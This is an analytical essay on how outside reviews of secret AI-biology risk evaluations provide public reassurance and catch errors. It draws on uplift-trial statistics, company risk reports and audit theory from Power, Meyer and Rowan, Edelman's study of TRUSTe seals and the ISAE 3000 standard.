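# Reviews of secret AI-biology evaluations: public reassurance and error detection

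## Secret AI-biology evaluations and the two purposes of reviewing them

An AI-biology evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some government institutes run their own. The results influence which safeguards the model gets and who may use it. Much of the detail stays secret, so a company or government may let a few trusted outsiders read the confidential material and then state in public whether the conclusion holds. This is a form of assurance, which is a statement by someone other than the author of a claim that others can rely on it. The outsiders are cleared reviewers, people whose security clearance or confidentiality agreement lets them see the material. The public cannot see it, so it has to decide how much to trust the reviewers.

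### From test to verdict

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are graded by a computer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that benchmarks make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most demanding common benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, and by mid-2025 the leading models were scoring higher. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little danger, but they find a high score much harder to interpret because benchmarks leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

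In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, try to get dangerous help out of it, and judge how good the help was. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, and most trials measure it by having experts mark a written plan. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests. Companies keep adding new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, in which the model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis.

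Someone then has to turn these results into a threshold determination, a finding on whether the model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. Anthropic uses two levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and had called the same finding for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". These determinations affect who can use a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, which the public gets as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and which vetted organisations can apply to use as Mythos.

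No score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the threshold's wording matters as much as the data. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, and it says its models may give threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new test.

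### One trial in the open

A published trial gives some idea of what the confidential evaluations contain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The novices received only safety training and, before being assigned to a group, four hours of training in how to use AI models. Their five tasks together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The staff who graded their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

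The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

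Other results in the same paper look less comforting. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A later, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the shared upper limit is a coincidence). A company that kept this trial private could truthfully announce either "no significant effect" or "about 40% more success", and readers who saw only the announcement would form quite different ideas of the risk depending on which it chose. The models tested are also old by now, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

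Outsiders can still check much of the paper. They can divide 4/77 by 5/76 to reproduce the 0.79, and they can see that the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before learning who had been in which group. Another laboratory can repeat the trial with newer models, and if the paper contains a mistake, somebody may still find and publish it years from now.

### What secrecy takes away

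A confidential evaluation loses all of that: the rival teams, the readers who recalculate and most of the chances of later correction.

Rival teams have already proved useful in this field. OpenAI's report on its model o3 listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on the virology test, using a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in its harder recommended format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who describe this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suspect that the easier format had hit its ceiling and hidden a real improvement. SecureBio could run this check because it owned the questions and had access to the models, but no outsider could have done the same with a company's private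 question set.

Some of the reasons for secrecy are good. Test questions and model answers may contain steps towards a weapon. Published questions leak into the next model's training data and spoil the test. A full account of how the testers got the best out of a model might help an attacker or a competitor. But Ho and Berg doubt that the risk of misuse explains everything companies leave out. Their example is an uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 in which the group without AI scored 25% and the threshold for significant added risk was a fivefold increase. That would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range. Disclosing it seems unlikely to help a terrorist. Companies also have a motive to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra safeguards and delay. Ho and Berg write that they could do little more than "take what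 the labs say on trust", even for the companies that had disclosed the most. Four of the eight companies had released nothing on whether they ran such tests.

Reed and colleagues measured the gaps in three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist that McCaslin and others wrote because evaluation reports often give third parties too little information to judge their quality. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The checklist also counts an item as met when a company withholds a detail as sensitive and a third party attests to it. This rule is sensible, and it relies heavily on the third party.

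### Five kinds of error

What might a reviewer find? The errors fall into five kinds, and they differ in how much a reviewer must see to catch them.

The company may have the wrong threat model, meaning its assumptions about who would attack and what would stand in their way. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. In their view, models can already put enough of this knowledge into words, and assessments that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. Most novices in the laboratory trial failed, which is some evidence against this view, but it is weaker evidence if the attacker of concern has some training and more than eight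 weeks. A reviewer who only rechecks a trial's arithmetic will not find out whether the threat model is wrong.

The analysis may leave out part of the system. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which is a developer's argument, often redacted, about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. The report left out the platforms on which outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that the filters against biological misuse on those platforms were off from May 2025 until April 2026, for about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made this correction itself, six months after the report, and nobody without access to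 the raw transcripts could have made it. Analyses may also miss the versions of a model that companies give to vetted users. According to GovAI's October 2026 report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies mostly test the standard public version and pay less consistent attention to these others.

Weak test design includes samples that are too small, questions that are too easy, and poor elicitation, which means too little effort to draw out what the model can do. Prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time can all change a score. Even in Hong and colleagues' careful trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model, and more practised users might have got more from it.

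With numbers this small, even minor errors in data or grading matter. If the graders wrongly failed one sample from the AI group, the true count would be five completions out of 77, and the risk ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.99. Two such errors would put the AI group ahead. A reviewer needs the underlying records to find these errors, because they won't be visible in the summary.

Last, the conclusion may be stronger than the evidence. A statistical result of "we found no significant difference" easily becomes "the model gives no uplift" in the executive summary. This is the only one of these errors that a reader can sometimes catch from the published text alone, provided the text includes the confidence interval.

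### Reassurance and detection

A review can affect whether outsiders accept a result and the body that produced it, which is its legitimacy function. It can also affect whether somebody finds and reports mistakes in the analysis, which is error detection. People tend to assume that error detection leads to legitimacy, and sometimes it does. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a non-biological part of Anthropic's February report, it caught a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" and judged the evidence inadequate, but still endorsed the conclusion on other grounds. Readers of the review learn about the faults and also get a reason to accept the result.

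A review can also achieve one purpose, reassurance or error detection, without the other. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts year after year, and investors relied on its approval until the energy company collapsed in 2001, though the audits had detected very little. In August 2026, Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, check part of its new risk report against internal documents, messages and code. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic printed them and called them fair. The exercise detected problems, but few sceptics will trust a company more because its own product has reviewed it. A review can also fail at both purposes, for example if an unnamed consultant skims a summary, finds nothing, and is cited in a footnote that no one believes.

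Legitimacy has practical value, so a trusted review is worthwhile even when there are no errors to find. Suppose a confidential evaluation is sound and its finding is true. If nobody outside the company believes the finding, it is nearly useless. Legislators may restrict a harmless model or ignore a well-founded warning about a dangerous one, and customers may resent safeguards that they take for marketing. A trusted reviewer gives people who cannot check the result themselves a reason to believe it.

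When a review reports no material error, outsiders can't tell from this clean verdict how thoroughly the reviewers searched. The accounting scholar Michael Power built a theory of the "audit society" around the comfort that such verdicts give.

Financial auditing has a definition that helps here. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality, in words that Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote, as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

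P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

A review can fail because the reviewer misses errors or because the reviewer doesn't report them. A reviewer who finds eight of ten errors and reports half of those scores 0.4, the same as one who finds four and reports them all. The first needs more independence, while the second needs more time, skill or access. Reviewers miss errors when they see a summary instead of the records. They can fail to report errors because the client has financial power over them. According to Simunic and Stein's summary of DeAngelo's account, auditors bid low for the first year and earn the money back in later fees, which they lose if the client leaves. Cleared reviewers may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to describe what they found, a problem accountants mostly avoid. With biological material, that ban may be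 justified.

The words "market assessed" mean that quality depends on what outsiders believe the probability to be. Simunic and Stein relate an argument from other work of the period that an auditor's credibility must depend on something people can observe, such as the firm's name, because the details of the examination stay undisclosed. In a secret biology review, the errors that the reviewers missed stay undisclosed too, so outsiders have little evidence to correct a mistaken belief.

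## Why a respected reviewer's approval reassures the public even if no errors were sought

In the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to much of British public life. Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) lists medical, technology, environmental, quality and teaching audits among the new kinds, and asks why a society would put so much effort into checking. His earlier pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (Demos, 1994), gave a first answer, which was that an audit can satisfy a public demand for accountability even when hardly anyone learns from it how good the audited work is. If he is right, a review of a secret biology evaluation could reassure the public even if the reviewer never looked for errors.

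### Power's argument

The demand for audits came from politics. Thatcher's reforms gave hospitals, schools and agencies more freedom to run themselves, but ministers still wanted control and had to account for the money. They could not supervise every organisation themselves, and auditors' reports let them answer for places they no longer ran directly. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, an account of Power's research by his university, describes a move from direct government to regulation at a distance, in which organisations control themselves and other bodies check that they do.

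It is hard to tell what such a check has achieved. If an auditor approves a company's accounts and the company prospers, the accounts may have been right or may have contained errors that never mattered. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of a 1994 chapter by Power, quotes his view that audit success or failure "is never a public fact" and his stronger claim that submitting to an audit "establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit". People tend to expect more of audits than auditors provide, and Power thought this suited both the auditors, who could charge for the higher expectation, and the regulators, who could appear to be in control.

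Auditors also began to examine an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself, because a large organisation does far too much for an outsider to examine. In a hospital, this might mean checking that the doctors meet to discuss deaths and keep minutes, without looking at how they treated any particular patient. This takes less work and is effective if the control system is, but it also lets an auditor approve a hospital where the meetings take place and the treatment is poor. A reviewer who confirms that an AI company followed its own testing policy has a similar problem, because the policy itself may be bad.

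Organisations then adapt to the audit by keeping records that an auditor can check, and over time they may come to favour work that produces such records. According to LSE, Power found that value-for-money audits, which were meant to assess whether public policies worked, drew attention to measurable outputs and costs instead. He also complained that in risk management, organisations concentrated on the risks that were easy to audit and ignored the difficult ones. An AI company under the same pressure might put its effort into benchmarks, whose scores anyone with the records can recompute, and neglect the difficult question of which obstacles would stop an attacker.

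Power argued that a scandal usually leads to more auditing instead of discrediting it. Because nobody has publicly agreed on what a successful audit would achieve, people blame the particular auditor or rules and ask for a stricter audit next time. The aftermath of Enron, four years after the book, fits this pattern. The US Congress tightened the rules for auditors and created a board to inspect them. But this is weak support for the theory, because if good audits do catch fraud, demanding better ones after a failure is also reasonable.

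Writing in The Independent on the day his pamphlet appeared, Power accepted that society needs audits, "and often very demanding ones", because business and the public sector both tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. But he complained that Britain had let one narrow kind of audit push out other kinds of accountability, especially local and face-to-face ones.

### Ceremony and comfort

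Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal arrangements because society regards them as proper. A firm has a safety department partly because it would look negligent without one. This "ceremonial conformity", as Meyer and Rowan call it, gives the firm legitimacy, which brings money, cooperation and protection from awkward questions, whether or not anyone is safer.

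One of Meyer and Rowan's examples closely resembles the commissioned review. Companies hire economists whose analyses help to persuade investors and customers, though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plan fails, the managers can point to the analysis as evidence that they acted prudently. Meyer and Rowan also list "endorsements by important people" alongside the Nobel Prize as outside measures of worth that organisations use. An eminent biologist's approval of a threshold determination could both make the finding more credible and give the AI company a defence if the finding turns out to be wrong.

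Ceremonial rules often get in the way of efficient work. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping a formal procedure on paper while people do the work in their own way. Close inspection would undermine this arrangement, so organisations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their part. This requires no dishonesty, since a company's managers may sincerely believe that the outside reviewers will catch any mistakes, while the reviewers believe that the company's scientists already have.

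Meyer and Rowan expect this to happen mostly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but they can't judge a high school graduate as easily. Where nobody can appraise the product, people inside and outside the organisation ask for rules that inspire confidence. A threshold determination is harder to appraise than a car or a graduate.

For *Getting comfortable with the numbers* (1993), Brian Pentland watched auditors at work and noticed how much depended on their feeling comfortable. An auditor can always run one more test, and no rule specifies exactly when to stop. Junior staff work on a figure until they are comfortable with it, then sign it off. Their signatures help a supervisor feel comfortable, and so on up to the partner who signs the public audit opinion, which comforts investors who know nothing of the tests. On this view,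 the auditors sincerely feel the comfort they pass on. But that comfort can come from careful testing or from simply trusting a colleague, and investors can't tell which.

### Why credentials stand in for quality

Economists use the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them, such as an operation that may or may not have been necessary. A review of a biology evaluation is an extreme case, because the event that would expose a bad review is so rare.

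The public would learn little about whether an approval was right by waiting to see if an attack happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rightly approved model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a biological attack, and a wrongly approved model has a 1% chance. The chance of five years without such an attack is then 99.5% for the safer model and 95.1% for the more dangerous one. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that the approval was right would be 51% confident after five years without an attack. Even an attack might not reveal whether the approval was right, since investigators might never find out whether the attacker had used the model.

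People who can't judge a review themselves tend to rely on the reviewer's degrees, senior posts, discoveries and security clearances, which are visible and take years to get. This is sensible, and often the best an outsider can do, because a virologist is much more likely than a passer-by to notice a badly designed virology test. But credentials are evidence of what a reviewer could do, and the value of a review also depends on what the reviewer did this time. A famous scientist who spends an afternoon with a summary has the same credentials as one who spends a month with the records.

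The economist Benjamin Edelman has worked out when a certificate should raise anyone's confidence. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, was writing about websites, but his reasoning applies to any approval. It uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Let T mean that the thing under review is trustworthy and S that it has the certificate. Then:

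P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

The result is higher than the starting belief, P(T), only if P(S | T) is greater than P(S | not T). This means a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of confidential analyses are sound and that a panel approves 95% of the sound ones. If it also approves 90% of the flawed ones, its approval should raise a reader's confidence from 80% to 81%. If it approves only 20% of the flawed ones, confidence should rise to 95%. The announcement would look identical in both cases. The reader needs to know how often the panel approves flawed work, and the panel's credentials are only indirect evidence of that.

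### Web seals that pointed the wrong way

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. To find out whether sites with the seal deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests of websites and on whose advisory board he disclosed that he sat. SiteAdvisor's systems gave every sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. For about half a million of the web's most popular sites, Edelman compared these results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and of a rival seal, BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau.

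| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If TRUSTe's members had been like other sites, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy, but Edelman found 50. The difference remained when he allowed for the sites' popularity and whether their addresses ended in .com or .org. Certified sites still did worse when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, a comparison he made in case certified sites were more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automated test.

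His explanation is adverse selection, the tendency of a badly policed market to attract the participants it most needs to keep out. A shop that everyone already trusts gains little from a seal, but a site that makes its money by sending junk mail gains more, because visitors might otherwise hesitate to give it their address. Rigorous checks would keep such a site out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it issued a certificate.

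BBBOnLine had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of its 287 sites, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with an expected 7 or so, but with numbers this small the difference is not statistically significant. The stricter checks also slowed the programme, which had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates in all. It later closed to new applicants.

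Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for TRUSTe's seal, even though it was a poor guide, because some users never learn to ignore it and others learn slowly. Later, worse members can therefore exploit the reputation that respectable early members created. In January 1998 none of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites was untrustworthy by his measure, and by January 2006 3.4% of 1,554 were. He had no record of the sites' past behavior, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did at the time of his study. The 3.4% covers TRUSTe's whole membership, while the figure for its members among the popular sites is 5.4%, so the size of the gap depends on which members one counts.

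TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list only because of a database error, and that two others had left the programme. Yet it accepted that an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". The best objection to Edelman's method is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe looked for different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's numbers are therefore of little use for judging whether TRUSTe applied its rules properly, but more useful for judging whether the seal misled people who took it as a general sign of honesty, as he thinks most users did.

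In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulating online privacy. The FTC (2015) later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and that its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews. Users could not tell from the seal whether a site had had its yearly check.

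The lesson applies only partly to AI biology. Adverse selection would require companies with weak analyses to want outside review at least as much as companies with strong ones. That could happen if approval were easy to get, but the opposite is also plausible, since a company that publishes nothing about its biological testing is unlikely to invite a panel to review it. Edelman's condition does carry over. An approval that flawed work can get as easily as sound work should not change anyone's mind, even when the reviewers are respected and sincere.

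### What the critics say

Other accounting scholars have criticized Power's thesis, and much of their criticism is fair. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, dispute his account of why auditing grew, his definition of audit, what he means by making things auditable, and how he connects audit to performance measurement. They are also more hopeful than he is that audits can do some good.

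The definition of audit matters most to anyone who wants to apply Power's theory. In the 1994 chapter, Power wrote that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea of audit. Maltby objects that this frees him from having to distinguish between kinds of audit. She finds a personal trainer offering an "audit" of his clients' muscles and wonders whether this counts too. Re-running a trial's statistics and interviewing a company's managers are very different activities, and a theory that treats them alike because both are called audits can't help anyone choose between them.

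Maltby also thinks that Power leaves out the people who want audits to work. Employees and creditors might have cut their losses if auditors had warned them earlier, and campaigners often demand environmental audits that companies resist. Some audits do embarrass the client, as when Ernst & Young reported dangerous conditions at a Nike factory in Vietnam in a 1997 audit that Nike had paid for. In the nineteenth century, the small shareholders of the Oldham cotton companies appointed amateur auditors from among themselves. These auditors had little prestige, but the shareholders relied heavily on the audited accounts, which they could read in the local newspapers. Readers of a secret biology review also have a direct stake in the work being reviewed, but they can't see it.

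Power's evidence also has a problem. Maltby reports that Christopher Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries and found no dramatic growth in the role of audit, and some decline. They called Power's thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain. Someone who studies only audits that became empty rituals can't learn how often that happens. Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Christopher Humphrey took a better approach in 2000 by looking for the audit society in health care, policing and schools.

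Maltby's final criticism is that Power's whole thesis expresses the anger of educated professionals at having to account for themselves. That may be partly true, but it has no bearing on whether Power is right about audits.

Power has answered his critics several times. He published *Second Thoughts* in 2000 in the *International Journal of Auditing*, which also published Humphrey and Owen's critique that year. In 2003 he came close to recommending selection on the dependent variable when he described the empirical task as being "to focus research and data-gathering effort on the evidence of negative consequences", words that Maltby quotes against him. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asks whether the thesis needs adjusting now that digital surveillance has blurred the line between accounting and security. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, takes up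 three of the critics' complaints: that he generalised from Britain, that he selected on the dependent variable, and that he never explained what keeps the audit society going.

He answers by pointing to a model he had published in 2021, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. It treats making an audit trail, the record people leave so that someone can check their work later, as a process that shapes the people and organisations involved. The same could happen in an AI company. Scientists who must document every test for a reviewer might gradually come to think of a good test as one that is easy to document, even if no manager tells them to. The model gives the thesis a mechanism, which it had lacked. It does less to address the selection problem, because the mechanism could be real but rare, and only comparisons across many audits would show how common it is.

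### Telling a ritual from a working check

Power's thesis is very hard to refute as a theory of society. It is confirmed if audits multiply, and also if they fail and people demand more of them. An audit that seems to succeed doesn't count against it, because according to the theory, success is never a public fact. Maltby complains that, on Power's terms, anyone who defends auditing becomes either gullible or addicted to it. The narrower claim that one particular audit is a ritual is much easier to test, because its predictions could turn out false.

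If a review is a ritual, flawed analyses will pass about as often as sound ones. Someone could test this by giving the reviewers material with known errors, but it is easier to look at how often they refuse or withdraw approval. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years and that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member. TRUSTe's own figure, that 12% of applicants fail, is evidence against this for admission, though it doesn't show how many should have failed.

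Records of the work can also help show whether reviewers looked for errors. Those who did will usually have left calculations, queries and corrections behind. In its case against TRUSTe, the FTC alleged that checks had never taken place. The client's response is also evidence, because a review that led a company to change its analysis, tests or safeguards had at least some effect on the work. The public's reaction can't settle the question, since even the most thorough review may reassure people.

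A review that finds few errors may be either effective or merely ceremonial. Companies that expect a searching review may correct their mistakes before the reviewers arrive, so even a very effective review could repeatedly find nothing wrong. Comparing drafts from before and after the company knew a review was coming, or testing the reviewers themselves, can help distinguish the two. Many real audits will fall somewhere in between, with reviewers who find arithmetic errors but never question the threat model.

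### What secrecy adds

Power, Meyer and Rowan, and Edelman wrote about other subjects, so applying their arguments to secret reviews of AI-biology evaluations is an inference, and no direct test supports it.

The reassurance begins with the reviewer's security clearance, which shows that an authority trusts the reviewer with secrets, not that the reviewer is good at finding mistakes in a small trial. The public may confuse the two. If a company announces that cleared experts have seen the full evidence, the announcement suggests that the matter is serious and that the experts know things others don't. Both impressions make it harder for an outsider to disagree.

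Prestige adds to the effect. A company that wants people to believe its result will look for well-known reviewers, and Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that their names will reassure the public whatever the reviewers did. The risk to their reputations gives famous reviewers a reason to take care, but secrecy reduces that risk because carelessness is less likely to be discovered.

Confidentiality gives reviewers a good reason to say very little, so a two-sentence report that would look suspicious in an open review looks responsible in a secret one. Readers then have no basis for estimating how often the panel would approve flawed work. Edelman could show that TRUSTe's seal was misleading because SiteAdvisor had tested the same websites independently, but outsiders have no independent test results to compare with a secret evaluation.

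Secrecy may make a respected reviewer's approval more reassuring, but it almost certainly removes the means of checking that approval. The first effect is a guess about how people react, and some readers will probably trust a secret review less because it is secret, particularly if they already distrust the company.

A secret review may also find more errors than an open one. Cleared reviewers may see raw records, and some errors, such as Anthropic's omission of its contractor platforms, are visible only in those records. Outsiders, however, have less reason to believe that the review found them.

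Reviewers can give outsiders some evidence to judge by without revealing anything dangerous. They can report degrees of concern instead of a plain yes or no. According to LSE, a House of Commons committee named Power when it recommended, after the banking crisis, that auditors use a graduated scale of concerns in their reports. Reviewers can also publish the faults they found, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's February report. Companies don't like having their mistakes published, so a published fault is some evidence that the reviewers looked for errors and were free to report them. A trivial fault is weaker evidence, because a panel could easily include one or two to appear thorough.

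## Establish what the reviewers certified

When a company says outside experts "independently reviewed" its biology evaluation, it could mean they confirmed that the company followed its procedure, that its report matches the evidence, that its reasoning supports the conclusion, or that the conclusion is true. Many readers will assume the last of these, which is the hardest to establish.

### Four statements behind one phrase

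Suppose a company runs a confidential uplift trial with 150 novices, concludes that its model is below the threshold for dangerous help, and asks a panel to review the finding. The panel could vouch for any of these statements:

| What the panel confirms | What it has to do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | Compare the written policy with records of what staff did | The policy may call for the wrong tests |
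| The report matches the evidence | Trace the reported figures back to the trial's records | The trial may be too weak to support any conclusion |
| The reasoning supports the conclusion | Judge whether the trial, as described, justifies the finding | The description may be inaccurate or leave something out |
| The conclusion is true | Look for dangers and evidence that the company never considered | The panel may have missed something too |

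A panel can accept one of these statements and reject another. In its review of Anthropic's February report, for example, METR found part of the evidence inadequate but endorsed the conclusion on other grounds. An expert who checks the reasoning from the text alone, without seeing the records, cannot tell whether the figures are right.

A reviewer who certifies that a company followed its safety policy should name the version, because policies change. Anthropic's (2026) update history for its policy lists version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and three revisions by the end of May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is dated 8 July. The May revision changed the threshold for novel weapons, so the same evidence could in principle have crossed the threshold in April but not in June.

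Claims about risk are also hard to certify as true because their wording is vague. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone strictly defines "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and expects the choice between them to be "kind of vibey". If a company uses "low" to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance and its reviewer uses it to mean 1 in 100, both can agree that a risk is "low" while their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

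### How accountants limit their promises

Accountants follow a standard called ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, when they give assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. Before accepting the work, the accountant must check that the criteria for judging the subject are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers can find out what they are. An undefined "very low risk" would probably fail this test, so the accountant would have to ask for a definition or certify something narrower, for example that the trial's published figures agree with its records.

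ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. To do this, the accountant works out where serious errors could arise, learns how the client prepared and checked the information, and designs tests to match. An accountant who wants to rely on the client's own controls must first test whether they worked. The accountant then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the figures are fairly stated in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. One wrongly graded sample might be material in a trial where four or five people per group succeeded, but trivial in a benchmark of several thousand questions.

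For limited assurance, the accountant does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The work must still cover the areas where serious errors are likely, but it may consist largely of asking the client questions and checking whether the numbers look plausible. The accountant must investigate anything that looks wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is materially wrong. The accountant must also summarise the work and warn readers that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Readers can learn more from the summary than from the label, because limited assurance can mean anything from barely enough work to be meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance.

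A negative conclusion can mean little. Suppose a company has graded thousands of answers and 2% of the grades are wrong. A reviewer who regrades 20 answers chosen at random has a 67% chance of finding no errors (0.98 to the power of 20). A reviewer who regrades 150 has about a 5% chance. If neither finds an error, both can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe sample sizes like these, and leaves the accountant to judge how much is enough.

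The level of assurance is separate from the statement it applies to. A reviewer could have reasonable assurance that a company followed its procedure without having a view on whether its model is dangerous. A panel of biologists has none of an accountant's duties under ISAE 3000 unless it agrees to take them on.

### The expectation gap

Since the 1970s, accountants have used the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what auditors do. Many people believe that a clean audit means the company is financially healthy and free of fraud. Auditors say only that the accounts are fairly presented and that their checks were thorough enough to have a good chance of catching a serious misstatement.

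Brenda Porter's 1993 survey in New Zealand, *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, suggests that public misunderstanding explains only a minority of the gap between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors deliver. Porter attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations and half to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that no law or standard imposed. The remaining sixth came from auditors failing to do what they were already supposed to do.

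A secret biology review could have all three problems. People might expect the panel to guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model, which is unreasonable. They might also expect it to check that the safeguards are switched on, which is reasonable, but the panel may have no duty to do that. Or it may have promised to check and not done so. Clearer wording corrects only the first problem. The second requires expanding the panel's duties, and the third requires someone to make sure the panel does the work.

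### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company's systems, internal processes and risks as a whole.

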